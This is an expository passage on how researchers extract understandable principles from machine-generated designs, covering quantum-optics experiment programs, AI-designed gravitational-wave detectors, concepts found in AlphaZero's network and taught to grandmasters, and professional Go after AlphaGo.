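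A counterexample would give physicists a design for a new experiment, while a proof would show that they need other resources to make larger states of this kind. Chandran and Gajjala have proved several new limits, including one of *n* − 3 dimensions for *n* photons when *n* is greater than four and both photons from a source share a mode. These limits narrow the search for programs like Krenn's. Here people have used the theory recovered from an artefact to prove results that the original program could not have stated.

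### Theseus and PyTheus

MELVIN's designs were lists of optical components, often with unnecessary parts, and Krenn's group needed weeks or months to understand some of them. Krenn and Champion recall that around 2019 the group wanted to do better but had no consistent definition of scientific understanding. They found one in de Regt's test of intelligibility, which led them to write a program whose designs would be easy to generalise.

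Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, describe the result, called Theseus. It searches over graphs instead of lists of components. The search starts with every possible edge in every combination of modes, which for six photons with three modes each means 135 edges. The program then adjusts the weights to minimise a quantity called the loss:

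L(ω) = (1 − F(ω)) + α|ω|<sub>1</sub>

Here ω is the set of weights, and F is the fidelity, which measures how close the resulting state is to the target state on a scale from 0 to 1. The term |ω|<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the constant α sets how heavily the program penalises large weights. Once the fidelity exceeds 0.95 and the weights are small enough, the program removes an edge and readjusts the remaining weights to compensate. It repeats this until it can't find a solution with fewer edges.

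Theseus is also much faster than MELVIN. On a benchmark of 81 entangled states, MELVIN found 51 in 150 hours of computing time, while Theseus found 51 in less than 15 minutes and 76 in two hours.

One of Theseus's designs was for a six-photon, three-dimensional GHZ state, which the graph proof had ruled out. The design produces the state only approximately, so it does not contradict the proof. The Maverick term uses one edge from each layer. Those three edges have weight ω and all the others have weight 1, so the Maverick term has weight ω<sup>3</sup>, while each of the three wanted terms includes only one weak edge and has weight ω. With ω = 0.1, the Maverick term is 10,000 times less likely than each wanted term, but the wanted terms occur only a hundredth as often as they would with ω = 1. The researchers could extend this method by hand to more photons and more dimensions.

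Theseus also found a design for heralded entanglement of a three-dimensional pair. In heralded entanglement, extra detectors signal that an entangled pair exists without measuring the pair. The researchers then worked out designs for any number of dimensions without further computation.

These extensions are good evidence of understanding by de Regt's standard, though the only people known to have met it are the specialists who built the program. Renato Renner, a physicist who reviewed the study, told Scientific American that people can naturally understand a graph better if it has fewer connections. Nobody appears to have tested other physicists before and after they studied the graphs, as Barman and colleagues recommend. Theseus's designs are also readable because Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger had already recovered the meaning of the edges and perfect matchings.

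The group later released an open-source successor called PyTheus. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus*, used it to produce a hundred experiments, again as graphs. This gives researchers more designs to compare, but they still have to find the patterns themselves.

### Programs that describe a family of experiments

Searching for one design at a time also takes far more computation as the number of photons grows. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) instead used a language model to look for the pattern, in the form of a short Python program with a variable N that would produce the right experiment for every value of N. They compare this to a program for drawing polygons, which repeats two instructions N times: draw a line, then turn left by 360/N degrees. The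 program is much shorter than a list of polygons, and a reader can see why it works.

The training method relied on designs being easier to check than to find. The researchers generated random programs, ran each for N = 0, 1 and 2, and calculated the three resulting quantum states. They then trained a model on 56 million of these examples to produce a program when given three states. The model had about 133 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and learned only from these artificial examples, not from human writing.

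They tested the model on 20 families of quantum states that other researchers had found interesting. People had already worked out general designs for four, and the model rediscovered all four. It also found general designs for two of the other 16, the spin-½ states and the Majumdar–Ghosh states, both from the study of magnetic materials. For six families, it wrote programs that were correct for the three states it was given but wrong for larger ones. For the remaining eight, it did not produce a program that matched even those three states.

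The failures are hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether general designs exist for all the families with the available components. The researchers ran the successful programs only for N from 0 to 4, two sizes beyond the examples. To be confident that a program works for every N, someone has to read it and see why the pattern continues. This seems feasible for the two new solutions, because the same group of photon sources repeats as N increases. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, also searches for programs instead of individual solutions, partly to make the results readable.

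Meta-design automates more of the recovery than Theseus does, because the machine itself writes a general rule. But a readable rule may still be wrong, since the six programs that stopped working after three states are just as readable as the six that succeeded.

### Laboratory tests

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from calculations. These rest on well-established quantum theory but may leave out practical problems such as misaligned beams. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) credits MELVIN's approach with a dozen new experiments in several laboratories around the world.

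Some experiments have tested the recovered principle rather than a design taken directly from the program. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (Kysela, Erhard and colleagues, 2019) reports using path identity to create high-dimensional entanglement in the laboratory. A team led by Lan-Tian Feng at the University of Science and Technology of China, working with Krenn, tested an extension of Zeilinger's 1994 experiment, using four photon-pair sources with overlapping paths that led to four detectors. Theory predicts that, depending on the phase, the four detectors either can all register photons together or never do.

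Feng's team built the whole experiment on a single chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist who was not involved, told Scientific American that a version on an ordinary optical bench would need a square metre of precisely aligned components. If one component drifted by a thousandth of the width of a human hair during that time, the effect could disappear.

Steinberg knew of nobody who had thought of this extension in the decades since the original experiments, and said people might never have done so. This makes the experiment a strong example of using a recovered principle. People took the idea behind an unusual source of entanglement that MELVIN had found and used it to design a different experiment, which worked when they built it.

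### What the people contributed

Krenn gives the program most of the credit for path identity. In his account for Dharna and colleagues, he says that no co-author invented the 2016 paper's theoretical idea, and that they only analysed the computer's output. Eric Cavalcanti, a physicist at Griffith University, is more cautious. He told Scientific American that the solutions may look creative to a scientist who interprets them, but that such algorithms were still far from producing truly new ideas.

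Krenn's description understates the human contribution. MELVIN produced one arrangement of components that met its criteria. People identified overlapping paths as the important feature, connected them to Mandel's experiment, and proposed using them for other states. They also chose which components to remove and recognised the number sequence that led to graph theory. The mistaken claim that larger GHZ states were possible also came from people, not from the program's output.

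In their 2026 essay, Krenn and Champion put more emphasis on this human work. They say people have found several general concepts by analysing machine-made designs. They also describe it as good fortune when people grasp the principle behind a machine's solution, as they did in quantum optics. Krenn was fortunate that his supervisor had worked on the technique MELVIN rediscovered, and that mathematicians had already studied the graphs. His group has not had similar luck with its designs for gravitational-wave detectors.

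## Gravitational-wave detectors that outperform human designs

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime from events such as black hole collisions. Krenn worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, physicists at Caltech, on a program that designs instruments to detect them. In simulations, dozens of its designs are more sensitive than a planned successor to today's detectors. The team published these designs as a collection, although it had explained only a few of them.

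### What limits a detector

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two L-shaped detectors in the United States, each with arms four kilometres long. A beam splitter sends laser light down both arms, hanging mirrors reflect it back, and the two beams interfere when they meet. *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) explains that a passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, which changes the interference pattern and therefore the power of the output light.

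In each arm, a pair of mirrors called a cavity traps the light for about 300 trips, so the arm behaves as if it were about 1,200 kilometres long. Even so, according to MIT, LIGO must detect movements one ten-thousandth the width of a proton.

Ground vibrations and heat disturb the mirrors, but at many frequencies the main limit is quantum noise, as the American Physical Society (2023) reports. Photons arrive at random moments, which makes the measured power flicker. They also push on the mirrors, and these pushes vary at random. A stronger laser makes the flicker less important but the pushes worse. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's group, gives the resulting limit for a simple interferometer:

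S<sub>SQL</sub> ∝ ħ / (mω<sup>2</sup>L<sup>2</sup>)

Here S<sub>SQL</sub> is the noise limit, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m is the mass of each mirror, L is the length of the arms, and ω is 2π times the frequency. Heavier mirrors and longer arms lower the limit. Physicists can also get below it with layouts in which the flicker and the pushes partly cancel.

### The universal interferometer

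Krenn, Drori and Adhikari estimated how many layouts are possible with one laser and N components, if light never travels in a ring. Suppose n of the components are beam splitters and the other m are mirrors. Each beam splitter can face two ways. The first can go in only one place, but each one adds two paths for the light, so the second has three possible places, the third has five, and so on. The beam splitters divide the light's route into 3n + 1 stretches where mirrors can go. The number of layouts is therefore

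2<sup>n</sup> × (1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1)) × (3n + m)! / ((3n)! m!)

added up over every n from 0 to N. This gives 225 layouts for three components, 59,759 for five, and more than a billion for eight. Many of them would perform equally well or be useless as detectors. Caltech Experimental Gravity estimates that people have explored about ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

Choosing between separate layouts is hard for a program that works by small adjustments. The team therefore built a simulated template called a quasi-universal interferometer. It is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter and mirrors around it, and some cells also have a Faraday isolator, which treats light differently depending on the direction it comes from. Lasers, detectors and sources of squeezed light sit around the edge. (Squeezed light has less quantum noise in one property, such as its phase, at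 the cost of more in another, such as its amplitude.)

Setting a mirror's reflectivity to zero is equivalent to removing it, so the program can gradually turn one layout into another by changing how much each component reflects. Suitable settings reproduce LIGO and many other known interferometers. Theseus also started with every possible connection and removed the unnecessary ones.

The program, called Urania after the Greek muse of astronomy, starts from random settings and adjusts them to improve a score. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, write a score of this type as

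𝓛 = (1/N) Σ log S(f<sub>i</sub>) + penalties

Here N is the number of frequencies tested, and S(f<sub>i</sub>) is the smallest distortion of space the detector can sense at frequency f<sub>i</sub>, so a lower score is better. The penalties apply when too much light passes through a component or reaches the detector. Urania keeps a pool of candidate designs and usually, but not always, develops the better ones further, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre design.

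The team tested each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, Urania found useless designs that were extremely sensitive only at the tested frequencies. The search took more than a million hours of processor time, mostly because the simulator, Finesse, is slow.

Urania's raw designs were far too complicated to build. To simplify one, the program sets each component to reflect as much or as little as possible, and keeps the change if the detector loses little sensitivity. This step usually removes most of the lasers and squeezed-light sources. Thompson used a similar method to find the essential cells of his tone detector. The team also removed unnecessary distances between components, replaced some cavities with single mirrors, and then reoptimised the remaining settings.

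### Fifty designs better than Voyager

The team compared their designs with LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade with cooled silicon mirrors. They first optimised Voyager's settings so that no design could outperform it through better tuning alone. They described 50 designs that beat this baseline, although one of their own counts gives 59, and published them online as the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo.

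Some designs cover a broad range of frequencies, from a few tens of hertz to 5 kHz. Others concentrate on 10–30 Hz to detect the early stages of mergers, 200 Hz–1 kHz for exploding stars, or 800 Hz–3 kHz for the vibrations after neutron stars (the dense remnants of some exploded stars) collide.

Within their target ranges, the designs improve on Voyager's quantum-limited sensitivity by a factor of three to five. A detector twice as sensitive can detect the same event twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. Caltech Experimental Gravity reports a roughly 50-fold gain in volume for the best neutron-star design, or 3.7 times the distance. For black-hole mergers, its broadband designs gain only a factor of two to five in volume, or about 1.3 to 1.7 in distance.

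These gains depend on conditions that a real detector might not meet. The team calculated that heat in the mirror coatings would cause unacceptably high noise in designs with very short cavities. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Longer cavities allow wider beams, which average out more of this noise. The broadband design still needs better coatings to get the full benefit at low frequencies. Some designs in the collection beat Voyager even when noise from heat and ground vibrations is included.

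Some designs also place 10-gram mirrors in powerful beams, where they would be hard to keep cold. Others need two lasers with precisely matched phases, though splitting one laser might work instead. The team changed components by 0.1% or 1% and checked whether retuning the lasers and other adjustable parts restored the sensitivity. It usually did, but a few components would have to be made very precisely. The team had not fully studied how much light the detectors would lose through misalignment, or whether operators could keep them stable.

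All these results come from simulations. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's page as of March 2026, nobody had built any of the layouts, though the group suggested testing the main physics of one on a tabletop in a Caltech laboratory. *DC response of an interferometer topology with an L-shaped cavity* (2026) is a tabletop study of a similar arrangement, but people had proposed such arrangements without Urania. The evidence that these designs work is therefore weaker than the evidence for the Princeton radio chips, some of which engineers built and measured.

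### Explaining the added ring

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari, who led LIGO's detector optimisation team in the mid-2000s, says the early designs were incomprehensible and had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". Even after the designs were simplified, the researchers needed months to understand one in which light circulates in an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. They realised that it probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

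The ring appears to be the three-kilometre filter cavity in the team's broadband design. The theory that fits it is called variational readout, which Jeff Kimble, Yuri Levin, Andrey Matsko, Kip Thorne and Sergey Vyatchanin described in 2001. It relies on the fact that random changes in the light's amplitude push the mirrors, and the mirrors' movement then changes the light's phase. In simplified form, the light that leaves the interferometer has

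amplitude<sub>out</sub> = a

phase<sub>out</sub> = p − Ka + signal

where a and p are the random fluctuations in the incoming light, and K is the strength of the mirrors' response, which is greatest at low frequencies. A detector that measures only the phase picks up the noise Ka. If it measures phase<sub>out</sub> + K × amplitude<sub>out</sub> instead, the two Ka terms cancel and leave p + signal. The difficulty is that K varies with frequency, so the detector has to measure a different mixture at each one. A filter cavity can do this because it affects each frequency differently.

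The team had several reasons to think the design worked this way. Its quantum noise, unlike Voyager's, did not rise without limit at low frequencies. The same is true of a speed meter, an interferometer that measures the mirrors' speed instead of their position. But when the researchers removed the optics between the interferometer and the detector, the remaining part responded like an ordinary LIGO-style interferometer. They also replaced that part with Voyager's and got the same response. The unusual behaviour therefore came from the added optics.

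They then simulated a weak laser beam entering the port where most of the quantum noise gets in. They varied its amplitude and phase separately and calculated how much of each variation reached the detector. Almost none of the amplitude variation reached it at any frequency, as expected with variational readout.

The design also differs from the original theory. A Faraday isolator sends a little light from the filter cavity back into the interferometer, where the light's pressure acts on the mirrors like a weak spring. This makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 Hz as it would be with the cavity sealed. With that comparison, the team explained a detail of the design as well as its resemblance to a known method.

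Caltech Experimental Gravity's page explains the broadband design differently, attributing the improvement to an internal cavity that partly cancels the arms' frequency-dependent delay. The tests that removed the optics and varied the amplitude supported variational readout, but the page gives no similar evidence for its explanation.

Adhikari told Quanta that the ring would have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive if the idea had been available during construction. That would have increased the volume of space it covers by a third to a half. The physics was already in the literature, but Urania brought it to the attention of people who could use it. MELVIN had done the same with Mandel's technique.

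### Two more explained designs

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari analysed two other designs by hand. One, for detecting gravitational waves from exploding stars, sends the interferometer's output into a ring that contains a 17-metre cavity with 10-gram mirrors, then returns some of the light to the interferometer. The researchers suspected that the pressure of light on these mirrors was amplifying the signal, so they also simulated the detector with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. The comparison showed that light pressure made the signal about 1,000 times stronger while adding little noise.

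Physicists call this effect an optical spring and had already studied it in LIGO's standard layout. The new design shows that it can also work in a separate cavity connected to the interferometer by a ring. The team describes this as a new generalisation of optical springs, and it is the closest they came to a principle that others could apply. Nobody seems to have used it yet to design a detector beyond those Urania found.

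The other design is for detecting collisions between neutron stars, and the team considers it the least intuitive of the three. One of its lasers shines in through a mirror at the far end instead of directly into the arms, and two additional cavities strengthen the signal at the target frequencies. The researchers simplified the layout of Urania's original version and accepted half its sensitivity. This cuts the volume of space the detector can observe to an eighth, so a 50-fold gain in volume would shrink to about sixfold.

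In the designs that have been explained, Urania combined and extended known ideas in new ways. Variational readout and optical springs were both known, and the arrangement of the arms in two of the designs resembles one that Ronald Drever proposed in 1983. These designs support a more modest claim than the one in an early abstract of the work, *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, which says that the best designs contain "entirely new physics ideas".

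### Publishing designs before explaining them

The team has explained three of the 50 designs in detail. Many of Urania's techniques are still "completely alien" to the researchers, according to *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's press release about the study. The team asks other scientists to study the collection for unfamiliar layouts and methods, and hopes it will suggest better ways to use existing equipment.

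The collection's overview plots each design's improvement over Voyager against its complexity, defined as the number of settings that still matter after simplification. Designs with fewer settings are a sensible place to start because they have fewer parts to trace. They can still be hard to understand, though, because even a few parts can interact in an unfamiliar way.

Readers can also compare designs to find what they share. The team has noticed that many of them use light pressure to reduce noise or amplify the signal, either in the arms or in extra cavities with lightweight mirrors. But all the designs came from the same template and simulator, so a feature may be common because the template and simulator made it easy to find.

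Finding more designs is becoming much faster. Like the Princeton engineers, Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues searched with a neural network instead of the slow simulator, Finesse. They then checked the results with Finesse and retrained the network on them. For a 3 × 3 grid, they reached a chosen sensitivity in less than three and a half hours instead of 32, with 2.2 million simulations instead of 25.6 million. They used simplified grids without squeezed light, so the gains may differ for full designs. Their method does not make the resulting layouts easier to understand.

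Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, avoid the problem by searching only among ordinary L-shaped detectors, so their search cannot discover a new kind of detector. Their program chooses where to put two detectors in the Spanish countryside, weighing longer arms against the need for tunnels and bridges, then tunes the mirrors. People can see on a map why a site scored well, and the researchers moved some detectors by up to 500 metres after looking at the results.

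Klimesch and Krenn argue in a conference abstract, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, that researchers will need new tools to understand designs like Urania's. Better optimisation may make such designs slightly easier to understand. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used language models to choose starting points and rewrite the search procedure, and got better simulated results than the comparison methods on all eight layouts they tested. In one example, a standard optimiser kept most of the original structure, while theirs almost completely shut off three of the light's paths and scored much better. Anyone explaining that detector would have three fewer paths to trace but would still have to work out what the others do.

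## Chess ideas taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Physicists could learn from Urania's designs but not much from the program itself, because it was only a search procedure attached to a simulator. When a program contains a trained network, people can study the network as well as what it produces. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford searched the network of AlphaZero, a chess program, for ideas that people lacked, then tested whether four of the world's strongest players could learn them.

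AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and estimates both a probability for each possible next move and the expected result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a move. The network starts with random settings and improves by playing against itself, without any human games or advice on strategy. AlphaZero reliably beat both top human players and the previous generation of chess programs, which shows that its strategies work.

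### Human concepts inside the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that human players already use. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as a position passes through 20 blocks of layers. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe can predict the concept in new positions, the activations contain information about it that a weighted sum can extract.

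Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with handwritten scoring rules. The researchers defined 116 others, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained separate probes for every block and for many stages of AlphaZero's training, which showed when and where each concept appeared.

Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then quickly became easier. The researchers also checked which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of the result. Material (the total value of a player's pieces) and space began to matter after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only at about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn.

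Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, independently reached similar conclusions by examining games between versions of AlphaZero. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which he attributed to its better evaluation of material. He thought the next two versions improved mainly in king safety.

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Boge and de Regt raised the same difficulty about the particle-physics network that relied on mass. In AlphaZero, most concepts became no easier for probes to detect after the tenth block, so the later blocks were either choosing moves or calculating something the probes did not cover. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to split the activations into factors, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. A successful probe does not prove that the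 network uses the information the probe finds.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in another type of chess network, which plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers therefore seem the best place to look for ideas that people lack, if such networks contain any.

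### Finding a concept without a name

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues proposed a way to find concepts that nobody had defined. They published the final version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and includes nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a concept vector, which is a direction in AlphaZero's activations.

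To find these directions without human labels, they used AlphaZero's search. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates as worse. The researchers assumed that the preferred line usually contains more of some useful concept, so they looked for a direction in which its activations score higher. The basic calculation is:

minimise ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every t ≤ T

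Here v is the concept vector, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, each T moves long. The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of v and adding up the results. The term ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, as in Theseus's formula, and keeping it small favours vectors in which most entries are zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall.

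A vector of zeros satisfies the formula as printed, so a working version must require some margin between the two scores. The example below uses a margin of 1 and an imaginary network layer with only two units.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| After two moves | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |

Let v be (a, b). The first row requires 2a + 2b to be at least 1. Many vectors satisfy this with the smallest possible total of 0.5, including (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). The second row requires 2a − b to be at least 1, and of the vectors with this total, only (0.5, 0) satisfies that too. The concept therefore lies along the first unit only.

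One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 units, so a single pair of lines leaves many possibilities open. To narrow these down, the researchers also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off from it a few moves later. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated almost equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

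The researchers also chose positions likely to involve advanced ideas. From AlphaZero's games, they kept positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and a 75-point gap means the stronger player should score about 60% against the weaker one.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

This process produced many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers first removed the vectors for concepts they could not teach to a weaker network. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the preferred line scores higher than a rejected one along the concept vector. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.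 They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others.

Students improved much more when trained on prototypes than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The teachability filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

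Students trained on prototypes also improved at random positions, again more than students trained on random positions did, so they seem to have learned some general chess skill along with the particular concept. People who studied the prototypes may have done the same.

The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the human directions and from AlphaZero's:

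novelty = min<sub>β</sub> ‖v − Σ β<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub><sup>h</sup>‖<sup>2</sup> − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖v − Σ γ<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>‖<sup>2</sup>

The directions u<sub>i</sub><sup>h</sup> come from human games and u<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup> from AlphaZero's, and β<sub>i</sub> and γ<sub>i</sub> are their best-fit weights. Each term measures the remaining error, so a positive score means AlphaZero's directions fit the concept better.

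In the two-unit example, suppose the main direction in human games is the first unit and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is the second. Using one direction from each, the vector (0.5, 0) would score −0.25, because it can be rebuilt perfectly from the human direction and not at all from AlphaZero's, and (0, 0.5) would score 0.25 for the opposite reason. Schut and colleagues repeated the calculation with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if its score was positive every time. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so fewer than 2% of candidates passed both.

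Schut and colleagues also counted the independent directions in 17,184 positions from each set of games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 and the human games 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something the human games lack. But a concept may pass the novelty filter even though grandmasters know it, because it could be rare in their games if opponents avoid the positions where it works. They acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, since almost any advanced idea in chess is related to a known one.

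A concept could also be a quirk of one training run. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and found that the networks differed in how they replied to the Ruy Lopez opening. One gave the Berlin defence a probability of 93%, while another gave it 6% and favoured a different move that grandmasters consider equally good. Looking for the same concepts in a second network would help to identify those that don't depend on a particular training run.

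### Testing four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who were current or former world champions and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. In phase 1, the players solved four puzzles per concept by finding the best continuation. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

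| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives player 4's gain as 6 points, which would be correct if the last set had contained 16 puzzles. Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards.

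These numbers are small enough for luck to matter. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three, and got worse on two. If gains and losses had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would have been gains about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But for 13 results with this pattern of gains and losses, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported. Player 1 also started at zero and could not have done worse.

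Even a real gain would not show that the players had learned the concepts. They might have improved through practice with this kind of puzzle, or realised that the answers tended to be surprising and begun to reject natural-looking moves. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming may explain part of the gain, but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas and so are arguably less susceptible to it than weaker players. They admit that the size of the effect is unclear and describe the study as a proof of concept.

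Their reply is plausible but untested, because they describe no control group. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. If they had improved just as much, the gain would have come from practice or a general feel for AlphaZero's style. The researchers made this kind of comparison for the student networks, but world champions have little time, and the researchers preferred to use it to test more concepts. Including some phase 3 puzzles on concepts the player had not studied would have taken less time.

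Other researchers cannot fully repeat the study, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, and the players' individual answers are private. But the puzzles are public, and the open-source program Lc0 reimplements AlphaZero's design. Researchers could give the same puzzles to a larger group of strong players, or look for concepts in Lc0's network.

### Ideas that are hard to put into words

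Schut and colleagues taught the players using only examples, partly because chess coaches already teach with themed puzzles and partly to avoid relying on written explanations that might be wrong. Their method for finding concepts also produces only a vector and a set of positions for each concept, without a description.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. White could then give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

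A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on the same side of the board as White's king. Players normally leave the pawns near their king in place to protect it. The grandmaster who saw both puzzles missed AlphaZero's idea each time and later called one of the key moves "not natural". The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in phase 1 and two of the four in phase 3.

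Someone who follows the moves can explain why either plan works, but it is much harder to say what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the position of a piece. This description could also fit many other good plans, and the researchers admit that it may not capture the concept fully. They describe another concept only roughly, as moving pieces from one side of the board to the other.

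The researchers also tried to relate the first concept to familiar ones by building a graph of how concept vectors influence one another. The graph linked the concept to an increase in White's space and to recapturing pieces. These links describe some of the plan's effects but would not help a player decide when to use it.

If the grandmasters' improvement was real, they may have gained understanding in de Regt's sense, since they could recognise what to play in a position without AlphaZero's calculations. But they have not recovered a theory that they could explain to someone else. A coach teaching the idea would have to use more of AlphaZero's examples. In quantum optics, by contrast, physicists could explain path identity in a few sentences and use it to design new experiments. The chess test also defined the best answers as the moves AlphaZero had found, so it could not show whether the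 grandmasters had gone beyond AlphaZero.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Records of professional Go provide evidence about many more players. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong Go programs became available to players over the next year or so. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

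They judged each move with KataGo, another program stronger than any person. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the probability of winning after that move and after the human's:

decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human move scores 97%. Average quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017. According to Shin and colleagues, other researchers confirmed the improvement, including Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*

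After the new programs appeared, players also suddenly began to depart from known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues measured this by identifying the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their records. For decades, this move had come later and later, as expected when the records grow.

These new moves also improved more than other moves. Before 2016, they scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09. A one-point gain on a single move is small, but such gains can add up over the dozens of moves a player makes in a game.

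Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found a similar improvement in the rest. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games differ from all earlier games by move 21. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommended move. The trend towards playing new moves earlier in the game hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the records, as if those moves had existed before 2016.

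Together, these tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. They are less effective at ruling out partial copying, because a move that differs from KataGo's choice may still match that of another program the player studied. Using KataGo as the judge also complicates the result, because professionals who train with such programs may learn to favour the same moves, including any mistaken ones. This probably accounts for little of the improvement, since these programs are much stronger than people.

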